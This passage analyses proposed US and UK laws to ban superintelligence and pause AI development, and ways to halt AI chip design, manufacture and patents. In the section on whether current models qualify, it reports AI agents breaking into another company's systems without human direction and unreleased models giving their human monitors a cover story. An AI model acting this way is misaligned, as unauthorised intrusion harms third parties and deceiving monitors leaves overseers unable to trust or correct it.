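The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that met a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that local communities could reject them. No law could guarantee all of this, but a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions. The conditions therefore mainly state what Sanders wants in exchange for ending it.

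The Commerce Department would also have to forbid exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world.

The bill does not restrict chip design, chip production or robots, although its findings quote warnings that robots will replace workers. It could still hurt chipmakers badly. They would struggle to sell better AI chips because American data centres could not expand and most foreign ones could not import the hardware.

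Enforcement would be fairly easy because a large building site is hard to hide. The Energy Department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits. But the text sets no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls this kind of policy unilateral disarmament. It argues that the bill would let other countries overtake American companies, and that Americans need advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own computer systems. The export ban partly answers this objection, because it would slow countries that depend on American hardware, but it would not affect chips that other countries make themselves.

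### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced their second bill on 23 September, according to a press release from that day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill still had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the legislation as "forthcoming".

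The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause other "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing a system to the public. David Manheim proposed something similar in the 2023 debate.

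The department would monitor the most advanced systems from development onwards, with advice from a board of scientists. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a command to shut down, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

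The pause has no fixed end date, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president who wanted faster AI development could appoint a compliant secretary, issue weak rules and end the pause within months, while one who was afraid of AI could prolong it by taking years to write the rules.

Individuals who broke or tried to evade the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies usually get their charters from a state such as Delaware, and the sponsors do not explain in their summaries how the federal government would cancel one. Congress could require AI companies to hold a federal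 charter, which a federal court or agency could then revoke.

A penalty as severe as dissolution might deter companies, but prosecutors might hesitate to use it against a leading AI developer because that would cut off the businesses and public services that rely on its models.

The bill targets AI models and the work of developing them. In their summaries, the sponsors mention no limits on chip design, chip production or robots. The bill involves hardware only through foreign policy, since the United States would seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop anyone abroad from building superintelligence.

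### The British bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME the same day, covers both the British and American efforts. Sobel warned Parliament that a superintelligence built in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

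ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, wrote the bill. Its full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is far more detailed than the American summaries, though the version Sobel introduced may differ in places. The draft bans superintelligence and regulates what it calls precursors, meaning the resources, skills and research that could lead to it.

The main resource is compute. The Home Secretary could require major suppliers of AI computing capacity to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, where known, what it is for. Any supplier that suspected a customer of breaking the law would have to report it. The draft sets no limit on how much compute a customer may buy.

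The skills are hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. They count only if an AI system can use them without meaningful human control. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as removing relevant material from training data. Deliberately working to improve one would be a crime.

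The draft also bans research aimed at letting AI systems do much of AI research themselves. This ban is the only part of the draft that covers chip design and production. Engineers could still design and make AI chips, but they could not work towards AI that did so with little human approval. Similarly, the provision on robots bars developers from improving an AI system's ability to design or obtain dangerous robots, but it does not ban the robots.

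People convicted of developing superintelligence, or of the banned research on automating AI research, could face life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with further daily fines if it continued. Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to a model and test it without letting the developer record how. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law.

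The ban would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. A model trained in an American data centre might still be covered if researchers in London had designed it. A laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, therefore could not avoid the law just by renting foreign chips, but it could move its researchers abroad.

Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a ban need not interfere with AI for defence, science or economic competition. The British draft fits this description poorly because it binds the government as well as companies. An official project to build AI that could hack enemy computers by itself would probably break the law. Improving a model's general abilities could also breach it, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at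 finding security flaws.

### Would a current model count as superintelligence?

The American sponsors changed their definition between the two announcements. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, covered systems that match or exceed human performance in a "broad range" of areas, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The 23 September summary changed the threshold to exceeding human performance in "most" areas. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity.

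Other legal texts define superintelligence differently. According to the text on Congress.wiki, S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, would forbid developers to deploy advanced AI unless they gave the government details of how it worked, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the bill's description of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives another definition, from a proposed change to a British cybersecurity bill.

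| Text | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds human cognition in a broad range of areas or could easily be changed to do so, or that could disempower humanity |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September | AI that exceeds human cognition in most areas, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| S. 2938 (2025) | AI that works alone for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition in most areas and might modify itself to escape control |
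| British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| British kill switch amendment | AI that can by itself compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability |

The published definition does not specify which human performance a model should be compared with or how officials should count the fields. A leading model sold today would beat an average adult on written tests in most academic subjects. By that standard, it arguably exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and the department would have to supervise its destruction. Compared with the best human expert in each field, the same model would do better in some fields and worse in others. It might also do well on an exam but badly in a job that lasts for months.

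The sponsors probably do not mean to ban today's models as superintelligence, since Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. The 3 September wording would have made an accidental ban more likely, because a model could have counted as superintelligence by matching people at a broad range of tasks.

Defining superintelligence by its power over governments avoids the problem with exam scores. OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face in July, would not meet the British definition because nothing they did suggests that they could have defeated the police or the army. But nobody can safely run a full test of whether an AI system could overthrow a government, so regulators would have to infer this from weaker evidence.

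The rules on precursors would therefore affect today's companies first. The July agents gained unauthorised access to another company's systems without human direction, which is almost exactly how the British draft defines the hacking skill. Under the draft, those responsible could face life in prison if OpenAI deliberately trained a successor to be better at hacking, though having built the July agents would not in itself be a crime. The American bill's ban on AI that can deceive humans could also cover current models, since the employees who spoke to Mills described unreleased models that gave their human monitors a cover story.

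Under the American bill, the new department would presumably decide which models qualified, with advice from its board. But the ban and the pause would have to begin before the department existed, so developers would at first have to decide whether their own models qualified, and prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that they had decided wrongly. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a company would have good reason to challenge the definition.

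The British draft gives a minister more of the decision. The Home Secretary would write the detailed rules and explain to Parliament why each precaution was necessary, reviewing the explanation at least every six months. A skill would count as having improved enough to matter if an expert in testing AI would conclude that from the evidence. A jury would still decide whether someone had committed a serious offence.

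### Which activity would stop?

Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, argues in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that Sanders never specifies whether the pause would cover training a new model, improving an old one or letting programmers alter existing models. A nuclear arms treaty can count warheads, he writes, but Sanders has not identified anything in AI that could be counted the same way. Mittal adds that a permit system would favour the largest companies.

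Mittal was criticising an open letter and a Fox News opinion piece by Sanders, so the objection does not apply equally to the bills. The data centre bill clearly identifies the activities it covers as construction and upgrading. The British draft has a long list of forbidden kinds of research, though some readers may find it too broad.

The objection is stronger against the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Casar has answered critics by pointing to the dangerous characteristics the bill would ban. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he also stresses that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. His answers explain what he fears most, but not which ordinary projects a company would have to stop on the first day. The published summaries give no size of training run above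 which development counts as "advanced", and do not explain whether a small improvement to an existing model would count.

A numerical limit such as Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP would make the pause much clearer. Letting the new department set the number would not help at first, because the pause would begin before the department could choose one.

People who share Sanders's fears disagree about the pause. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary. Miotti objects that slowing all AI would leave the danger of extinction in place, and argues that the law should forbid superintelligence and leave other AI alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes a researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer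 at Google DeepMind who endorsed the whole bill.

### Prospects in London and Washington

Sobel's bill has little chance of becoming law. Private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, rarely get enough parliamentary time. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support this one, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said the bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November and that it would probably go little further.

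The government has left room for narrower measures. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring action on particular national security risks. A House of Commons committee has since called for a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under that proposal, officials would order halts case by case.

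Burnham's position has also hardened. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warns that AI that can improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous tipping point, and he promises to seek an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. His proposals cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection against misuse, but do not include a ban. Sobel accepts in a PoliticsHome article that his bill may not produce an international agreement on its own.

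The sponsors of the US bill wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress in the November midterm elections. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to lead the new Congress's agenda, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The news site Transformer argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI laws have become much more likely.

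A ban is still a long way off. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so Sanders and his allies will have to reintroduce both of theirs. President Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Many Democrats may also prefer something milder. In July members of both parties sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! "Çernobil boyutunda felaket" uyarısı geldi*, published by Mynet. A law like that has a better chance of passing because it lets development continue.

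*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, held this view, while 8% thought development was too slow. The poll is weak evidence of support for the Sanders–Casar bill, because someone can think AI is developing too fast and still prefer safety tests to a ban.

The data centre bill may have broader support. The Los Angeles Times reports another poll in which 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose data centres. But much of this opposition concerns pollution and other local effects, so it could fade if companies dealt with those complaints, even if the AI became no safer.

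## Stopping the production and design of AI chips

Under either of the Sanders bills, Nvidia could keep designing better AI chips and fabs could keep making them. Several researchers and campaigners have proposed laws that would stop one or both. They think this is practical because only a few firms can do each step of making an AI chip. But most of these steps are also used to make chips for phones, games and scientific computers.

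### From a design to a finished chip

| Step | Leading firms | What a government could order |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google (United States) | No new designs above a performance limit |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | No software licences for designers of AI chips |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | No sales or servicing |
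| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | No AI chip orders, or none without a licence |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | No sales to makers of AI chips |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan), Amkor, Intel (United States) | No joining of this memory to powerful processors |

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to MIRI's notes to a draft treaty. Nvidia owns no fabs and sends its designs to TSMC to be made. If Congress banned more powerful designs, TSMC could still make the existing ones in any quantity, so AI chips would stop improving without becoming scarce. Designers in other countries could keep working on more powerful chips unless their governments joined the ban.

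Engineers need chip design software because a modern chip has tens of billions of transistors. An amendment on the website of the House Rules Committee (2026) lists this software among the technologies in which America and its allies have an advantage. Vendors typically license it for each engineer. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes a 2005 study in which a consultant put the minimum cost for a small company at $10 million a year. The vendors therefore know who their customers are, and a government could order them to turn some away. But companies use the same programs to design phone chips, and a copy that a customer has already unlocked may keep working.

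The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling them. Germany could block exports of the optics they depend on, which come from the German company Zeiss. Fabs would keep the machines they already had, but these would gradually fail without ASML's parts and engineers.

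Even a complete freeze on lithography would leave another way to build more powerful chips. Manufacturers increasingly join several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports that by 2029 TSMC expects a top package to hold 48 times as many computing transistors as a 2024 package built with an older process. A factor of four comes from finer manufacturing, and a factor of twelve comes from using 24 dies instead of two. The comparison overstates TSMC's progress, since leading designers had already moved beyond that older process by 2024, but most of the planned growth would still be possible under a freeze on lithography.

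Fabrication is the most concentrated step after lithography. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and MIRI thought only two or three of its plants could run the process behind most AI chips in 2025. That number is rising quickly. The October 2026 Taiwanese report *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意* (NOWnews) quotes TSMC's chairman as saying that every AI customer works with the company. He said nearly 20 new plants were under way, 13 of them in Taiwan. Samsung could replace only part of this output, since its most advanced process reportedly produces working chips only a little over half the time (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*).

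Taiwan has direct authority over most of TSMC's plants, but the United States has power over them too. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, it can require a licence for a chip that a foreign company made with American technology, software or equipment. Advanced fabs cannot do without these, according to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (US Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rules cover exports and transfers abroad, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to stop a fab in Arizona from supplying an American data centre.

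High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data fast enough to keep it busy. Two or three companies dominate the market. American export rules already cover memory that moves more than two gigabytes a second for each square millimetre of its package. Without high-bandwidth memory, designers could use ordinary graphics memory or put more memory on the processor itself. The resulting chips would work, but they would be slower at many AI tasks.

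Packaging joins the memory to the processor. TSMC has ten advanced packaging plants, according to UDN's *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%* (2026). All of this capacity is in Taiwan, so TSMC has to fly wafers (the silicon discs on which it prints chips) there from Arizona, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) explains. The same article estimates that Intel's rival technology could handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027. TSMC's capacity should reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

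High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are better targets than lithography for a law aimed only at AI. Fabs use the same EUV machines to make advanced phone processors, but phones do not use high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* notes that some processors for ordinary servers also need advanced packaging, so limits on packaging would affect them too.

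### What the written proposals would stop

Proposals to halt chip development are older than the present AI boom. In a paper he worked on between 2009 and 2012, Anthony Berglas argued for making it illegal to produce faster computer chips. He compared chips to plutonium because both take a large industry to make, while a small team might write the final program for an intelligent machine or assemble a bomb. Berglas later stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

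Gwern developed a similar idea in *Slowing Moore's Law*, much of which dates from 2012. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gwern mainly considered how to delay the simulation of whole human brains, which would need enormous computing power. He argued that governments could cause such a delay by regulating a small number of chip factories, or fabs. A secret fab would be hard to hide, because a large one can draw 60 megawatts of power, and hard to afford, because TSMC estimated in 2017 that its next plant would cost $20 billion.

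The essay also gives examples of how easily production can fail. In 2010 the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dipped for less than a tenth of a second, which cut world output of that type of memory by 7.5% for the quarter. Floods in Thailand hit hard-drive factories in 2011, and one large buyer then waited two years for the price of storage to return to its earlier level. Prices fell more slowly after that. Gwern takes this as evidence that an industry does not quickly make up lost progress, which would reduce the hardware overhang after a halt. The example is ambiguous, because hard-drive makers were merging at the time and may have felt less pressure to cut prices.

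Gwern does not argue that governments should slow chips down. He says that he cannot make that case, and examines only whether they could.

The LessWrong post *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* recommends discussing a ban on faster SIMD processors, or severe regulation of them, so that politicians have the option ready. SIMD processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which is how AI chips get most of their speed, and the post calls them "the enriched uranium of AI." It gives no performance limit, although a ban would need one. Intel's and AMD's general-purpose processors, which the post treats as a separate category, have included some SIMD circuits since the 1990s, so a ban on the design feature alone would cover almost every laptop.

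PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, prioritizes pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 and tracking the chips that could train them. It also suggests that governments "consider" limits on lithography, chip design and new types of hardware, such as chips that compute with light, in case people become able to train a superintelligence on consumer hardware. The group is right to prepare early. If governments waited until consumer hardware was powerful enough, a ban would come too late because millions of people would already own it.

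In 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger proposed the most drastic plan, to dismantle the AI chip supply chain. Governments would close the factories that make advanced AI chips and get rid of existing chips. They would compensate the companies and pay people who handed in unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. They might also watch the industry's former employees to make sure nobody restarted it in secret. Krueger argues that this would be less intrusive than leaving the hardware in place and monitoring what everyone does with it.

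Krueger's plan does not specify how much of TSMC would have to close. He expects phones and laptops to remain available, but TSMC makes their processors too. He also mentions the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Closing them would do much wider damage, because manufacturers melt silicon for all kinds of chips in crucibles made with quartz from there.

MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the most detailed of these proposals. Under Article VI, a new international agency would track AI chips from the fabrication of their processors and memory to their installation in a registered data centre. Production would stop only at plants the agency could not monitor. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but the agency would examine each sale of chipmaking equipment more strictly, because a country that bought a whole supply chain and then left the treaty could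 make chips for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor chipmaking equipment.

MIRI's notes also consider a ban on all new AI chips, in case monitoring fails. A ban would make it harder to divert chips to secret projects, but people would lose the benefits of using those chips to run permitted AI. Inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that the fabs made only other chips.

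Under Article VIII, restricted research includes designing more powerful or efficient AI chips and improving how AI-relevant chips are made. The agency would decide which projects could continue under monitoring and which to ban.

MIRI would limit how good AI chips become but let fabs keep making them, whereas Krueger would remove them. The later agreement by Scher and colleagues would also track new chips and let production continue. Allowing production keeps more of the benefits of AI, but the world's computing capacity would keep growing, and the scheme would then depend on inspectors finding out what people were doing with the chips.

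### Defining an AI chip by its performance

MIRI's draft defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations" and leaves the precise definition to an annex. A test based on purpose is easy to evade, because a company could sell the same chip for graphics or science. To prevent this, the draft allows the definition to include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but such a definition could cover a great many computers.

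American export rules rely mainly on performance. They give each chip a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each input

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or 15,840. Multiplying by the number of bits lets officials compare chips that use different number formats. If a chip supports several formats, the highest score counts.

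Under the text the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025, the strictest controls apply to any chip that scores 4,800 or more. They also apply to chips that score at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or higher. Performance density is the score divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. The second test prevents a company from splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones that are just as efficient.

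The government added the density test after an earlier rule failed. In 2022 it controlled only chips that combined high performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. In 2023 the government replaced the connection-speed criterion with one for performance density. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, officials also created a "grey zone" of chips just below the main limit, which companies had to report before exporting.

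Nvidia made chips that fell below the new limits too. The grey zone began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's H20 scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9. For gamers, Nvidia replaced the RTX 4090 graphics card, which scores about 5,300, with a Chinese version that scored about 4,700. Both chips were legal, so Nvidia could sell them openly. Any fixed limit in a halt would encourage chipmakers to do the same.

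Governments can also change the limit. According to the Federal Register (2026), the case-by-case review of sales to China that began in January 2026 covers chips that score up to 21,000, more than four times the old limit, if their memory is not too fast. The review also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment. This requirement would be useful in a halt because it means officials do not have to trust the manufacturer's figures.

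### Using more chips to get around a cap

If a law banned making any chip that failed either of the two strictest American tests, a developer could still get the computing power of 100,000 H100s from weaker chips.

A developer could use a large chip that scores just under 4,800. To keep its density below 5.92, the chip would need an area of at least 4,800 ÷ 5.92, or about 811 square millimetres. An H100 is almost exactly that size but performs 3.3 times as much work, so the developer would need 3.3 times as many chips and 3.3 times as much silicon to do the same work.

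The other option is a small chip that scores just under 1,600, which exempts it from the density test. It could be as efficient as an H100 and about a tenth of the size. The developer would need almost ten times as many chips but no more silicon in total.

The table assumes that an H100 costs $30,000 and draws 1.2 kilowatts, about as much as the average American home, and that a chip's cost depends on its area. The power figure for the large chip is a maximum, because a slower chip would probably draw less than an H100.

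| | H100 | Large chip under the cap | Small chip under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 15,840 | 4,800 | 1,600 |
| Area in square millimetres | 814 | 811 | 82 |
| Chips needed | 100,000 | 330,000 | 990,000 |
| Total cost | $3 billion | $9.9 billion | $3 billion |
| Total power | 120 megawatts | Up to 396 megawatts | 120 megawatts |

With large chips, the cap would cost the developer an extra $6.9 billion and require up to 276 megawatts of additional power. This would be a significant burden, but the cost of leading training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year, so companies have recently been accepting an increase of this size every year.

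The table leaves out a delay that raises the cost of both options. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, and they spend more time waiting when there are more of them. If waiting cut each chip's useful work by a quarter, the developer would need 440,000 large chips, costing $13.2 billion, or 1.32 million small ones, costing $4 billion.

A cap would be a greater burden relative to newer chips. Rubin scores about 140,000 by Nvidia's figures. Matching a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips would take nearly 1.2 million large capped chips, which would cost about $35 billion and draw up to 1,400 megawatts. The small chips would again avoid most of this extra cost, but the developer would have to connect 3.5 million of them. A cap on each chip would therefore slow the largest projects without stopping them, and the delay would grow as long as the cap stayed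 fixed.

Legislators could remove the 1,600 minimum from the density test, which would close the small-chip loophole. Officials would then have to examine many more ordinary chips, including phone processors with AI cores.

A limit on total computing power would be harder to avoid. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a centre that gives such a company access to a combined score above 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or 2,500 of the large capped chips, so using the capped chips gives no advantage. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the chips in data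 centres that operate as a single pool, so splitting them between buildings does not help either. But the rule applies only to chips that score at least 1,600, so a supplier could still send such a centre any number of the small capped chips without this licence.

A halt could use the same method and count the small chips too, but it would then regulate use as well as production. Officials would have to know who controlled the chips after they left the factory, including those already installed.

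### Checking designers and fabs

A performance limit works only if somebody can check it before the chips are sold. Fabs are poorly placed to do this because they manufacture other companies' designs, and their contracts may forbid them from studying the design files. Even with the files, it can be hard to work out how fast the finished chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in January 2025 that customers could lie about performance, and that Chinese companies had repeatedly used intermediaries and shell companies to get around its controls.

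Customers can also get around the rules by using different companies for fabrication and packaging. The government had told fabs to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have another company combine them into a much more powerful product. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limit anyway.

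The 2025 rule therefore relies on things that fabs can measure. A fab knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can estimate the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the number that fit in each square millimetre. If the process is advanced, the fab must assume that the product is a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer vouches for the chip's performance, or the fab or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is somewhat higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

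Counting transistors is a crude way to identify AI chips. Apple's A17 Pro phone processor has 19 billion and would be allowed. The company's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion, more than an H100, although it is far slower at AI work. Performance distinguishes AI chips from other processors much better, but a fab cannot easily check it, so the system depends heavily on knowing which designers to trust.

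The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring fabs and packaging companies to get a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any country if the designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". Only designers headquartered in listed countries can become authorised. Holland & Knight points out that this excludes Israeli firms, which need full approval. The United States has built much of a licensing system for chip designers, though only for exports. A government that wanted a halt could extend the system to domestic sales and refuse approval to anyone designing a more powerful AI chip.

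Vendors of chip design software could report customers who were working on very large processors, or withdraw their licences. Reports could give an earlier warning than monitoring fabrication, which is where Article VI of MIRI's proposed agreement begins. Leaving out software controls is reasonable as long as inspectors cover every capable fab, because a design is harmless until somebody manufactures it. The controls would matter more if a country with good fabs of its own, such as China, stayed outside the agreement.

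Inspectors at the fabs would need very accurate records. About ten of the largest packages that TSMC now makes fit on one wafer. Somebody who diverted 1% of the company's expected 130,000 wafers a month would get about 13,000 packages a month, and after three months would have enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre. TSMC says that more than 98% of these packages work, so a thief could record good packages as part of the 1% or 2% that normally fail.

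Article V of MIRI's treaty addresses this sensibly by treating broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction. Inspectors would have to track scrap as carefully as finished chips, at dozens of plants once TSMC's expansion is complete. This would be demanding, but much less work than inspecting every company that uses computers.

### Phones, games and scientific computing

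MIRI's notes support the prediction in *If Anyone Builds It* that consumers would notice little. According to the notes, inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying grids of numbers.

The claim is convincing for phones in the short term. The AI core in Apple's A17 Pro scores about 280, far below any limit in the American rules. A ban on AI chips might even help phone buyers at first. TSMC has been converting older production lines and building new plants to meet demand from AI companies, and some of that capacity would become available for other products.

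The claim is weaker if the law also stops improvements in manufacturing, as Article VIII could. TSMC's newest process serves both phones and AI data centres, so a ban on its successor would hold back both. Losing AI customers' orders would also slow TSMC's research. Krueger accepts some of this loss and says that phones and laptops have not improved much recently anyway. Gwern took the loss more seriously, warning that slower progress in chips would keep processors expensive, particularly for poorer countries, and that any delay in economic growth leads to deaths.

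Games are the hardest case because graphics cards and AI chips share the same basic design. The LessWrong post says that a ban on faster parallel processors would affect games. Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 to gamers, yet it scores above 4,800. American export rules offer exceptions for such cards if companies do not design or market them for data centres. In a halt, those exceptions would create a loophole, since a developer could buy thousands of gaming cards and connect them.

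Legislators could instead ban only chips with high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards do not normally use. Article VIII would add restrictions on research into training AI with consumer hardware. Gamers could then keep today's cards but probably would not get much faster ones, because each improvement would also make the cards more useful for AI.

Scientists would lose more than *If Anyone Builds It* suggests. Its supplement says researchers also use AI chips to simulate physics and the weather, and cites Nvidia's revenue as evidence that the vast majority of use is for AI. That is probably right, but it shows only that scientists buy a small share of the chips. A laboratory that needed a new supercomputer would still have to go without one or build it with slower processors.

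Allowing chips that perform only 64-bit operations could spare some of this work. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, whereas AI developers usually train models with 16 bits or fewer. An H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which would give it a score of about 4,300 if it could perform no other kind. A chip limited to 64-bit operations could therefore match the H100 at 64-bit simulation and stay under the 4,800 limit. MIRI's treaty already lets inspectors restrict the number formats that chips may use.

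But somebody would have to pay to design that chip. Scientists currently benefit from research that AI companies fund, and they might be too small a market to support an advanced processor on their own. The chip would also be of little use to the growing number of scientists whose research relies on AI models.

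## Freezing chip patents

A government could try to slow AI chip development by telling its patent office to stop granting patents on AI chips, which would not require inspecting fabs. The idea comes up in discussion, but no bill, treaty draft or named campaigner seems to propose it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying a research halt, and mentions patent law only as a precedent for reviewing research before publication. Most online discussion of patents and AI is about the opposite plan, in which activists would obtain patents and use them to block developers.

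### What a patent does

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, countries must offer this protection for at least 20 years from the application date. The agreement also requires applicants to describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

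A patent does not give its owner permission to build the invention. The owner of a patent on a new chip may need a licence for an older patent that covers part of it, and would have to obey any law that banned the chip.

Suppose an American company invents a circuit that lets an AI chip do twice as much work with the same power, and applies for a patent in January 2027. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months, so from July 2028 engineers anywhere can read how the circuit works. If the American office grants the patent, only the company and its licensees may use the circuit in the United States until January 2047. Firms in a country where the company has no patent may use it freely there.

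If the law forbids patents on AI chips, a company can still use a circuit it designed in its own chips, because it doesn't need a patent to do that. If the patent office has already published the company's application, rivals can use the circuit too. A company that knows about the freeze in advance will probably keep the design secret instead of applying.

| What happens | Who may use the circuit | Who learns how it works |
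|---|---|---|
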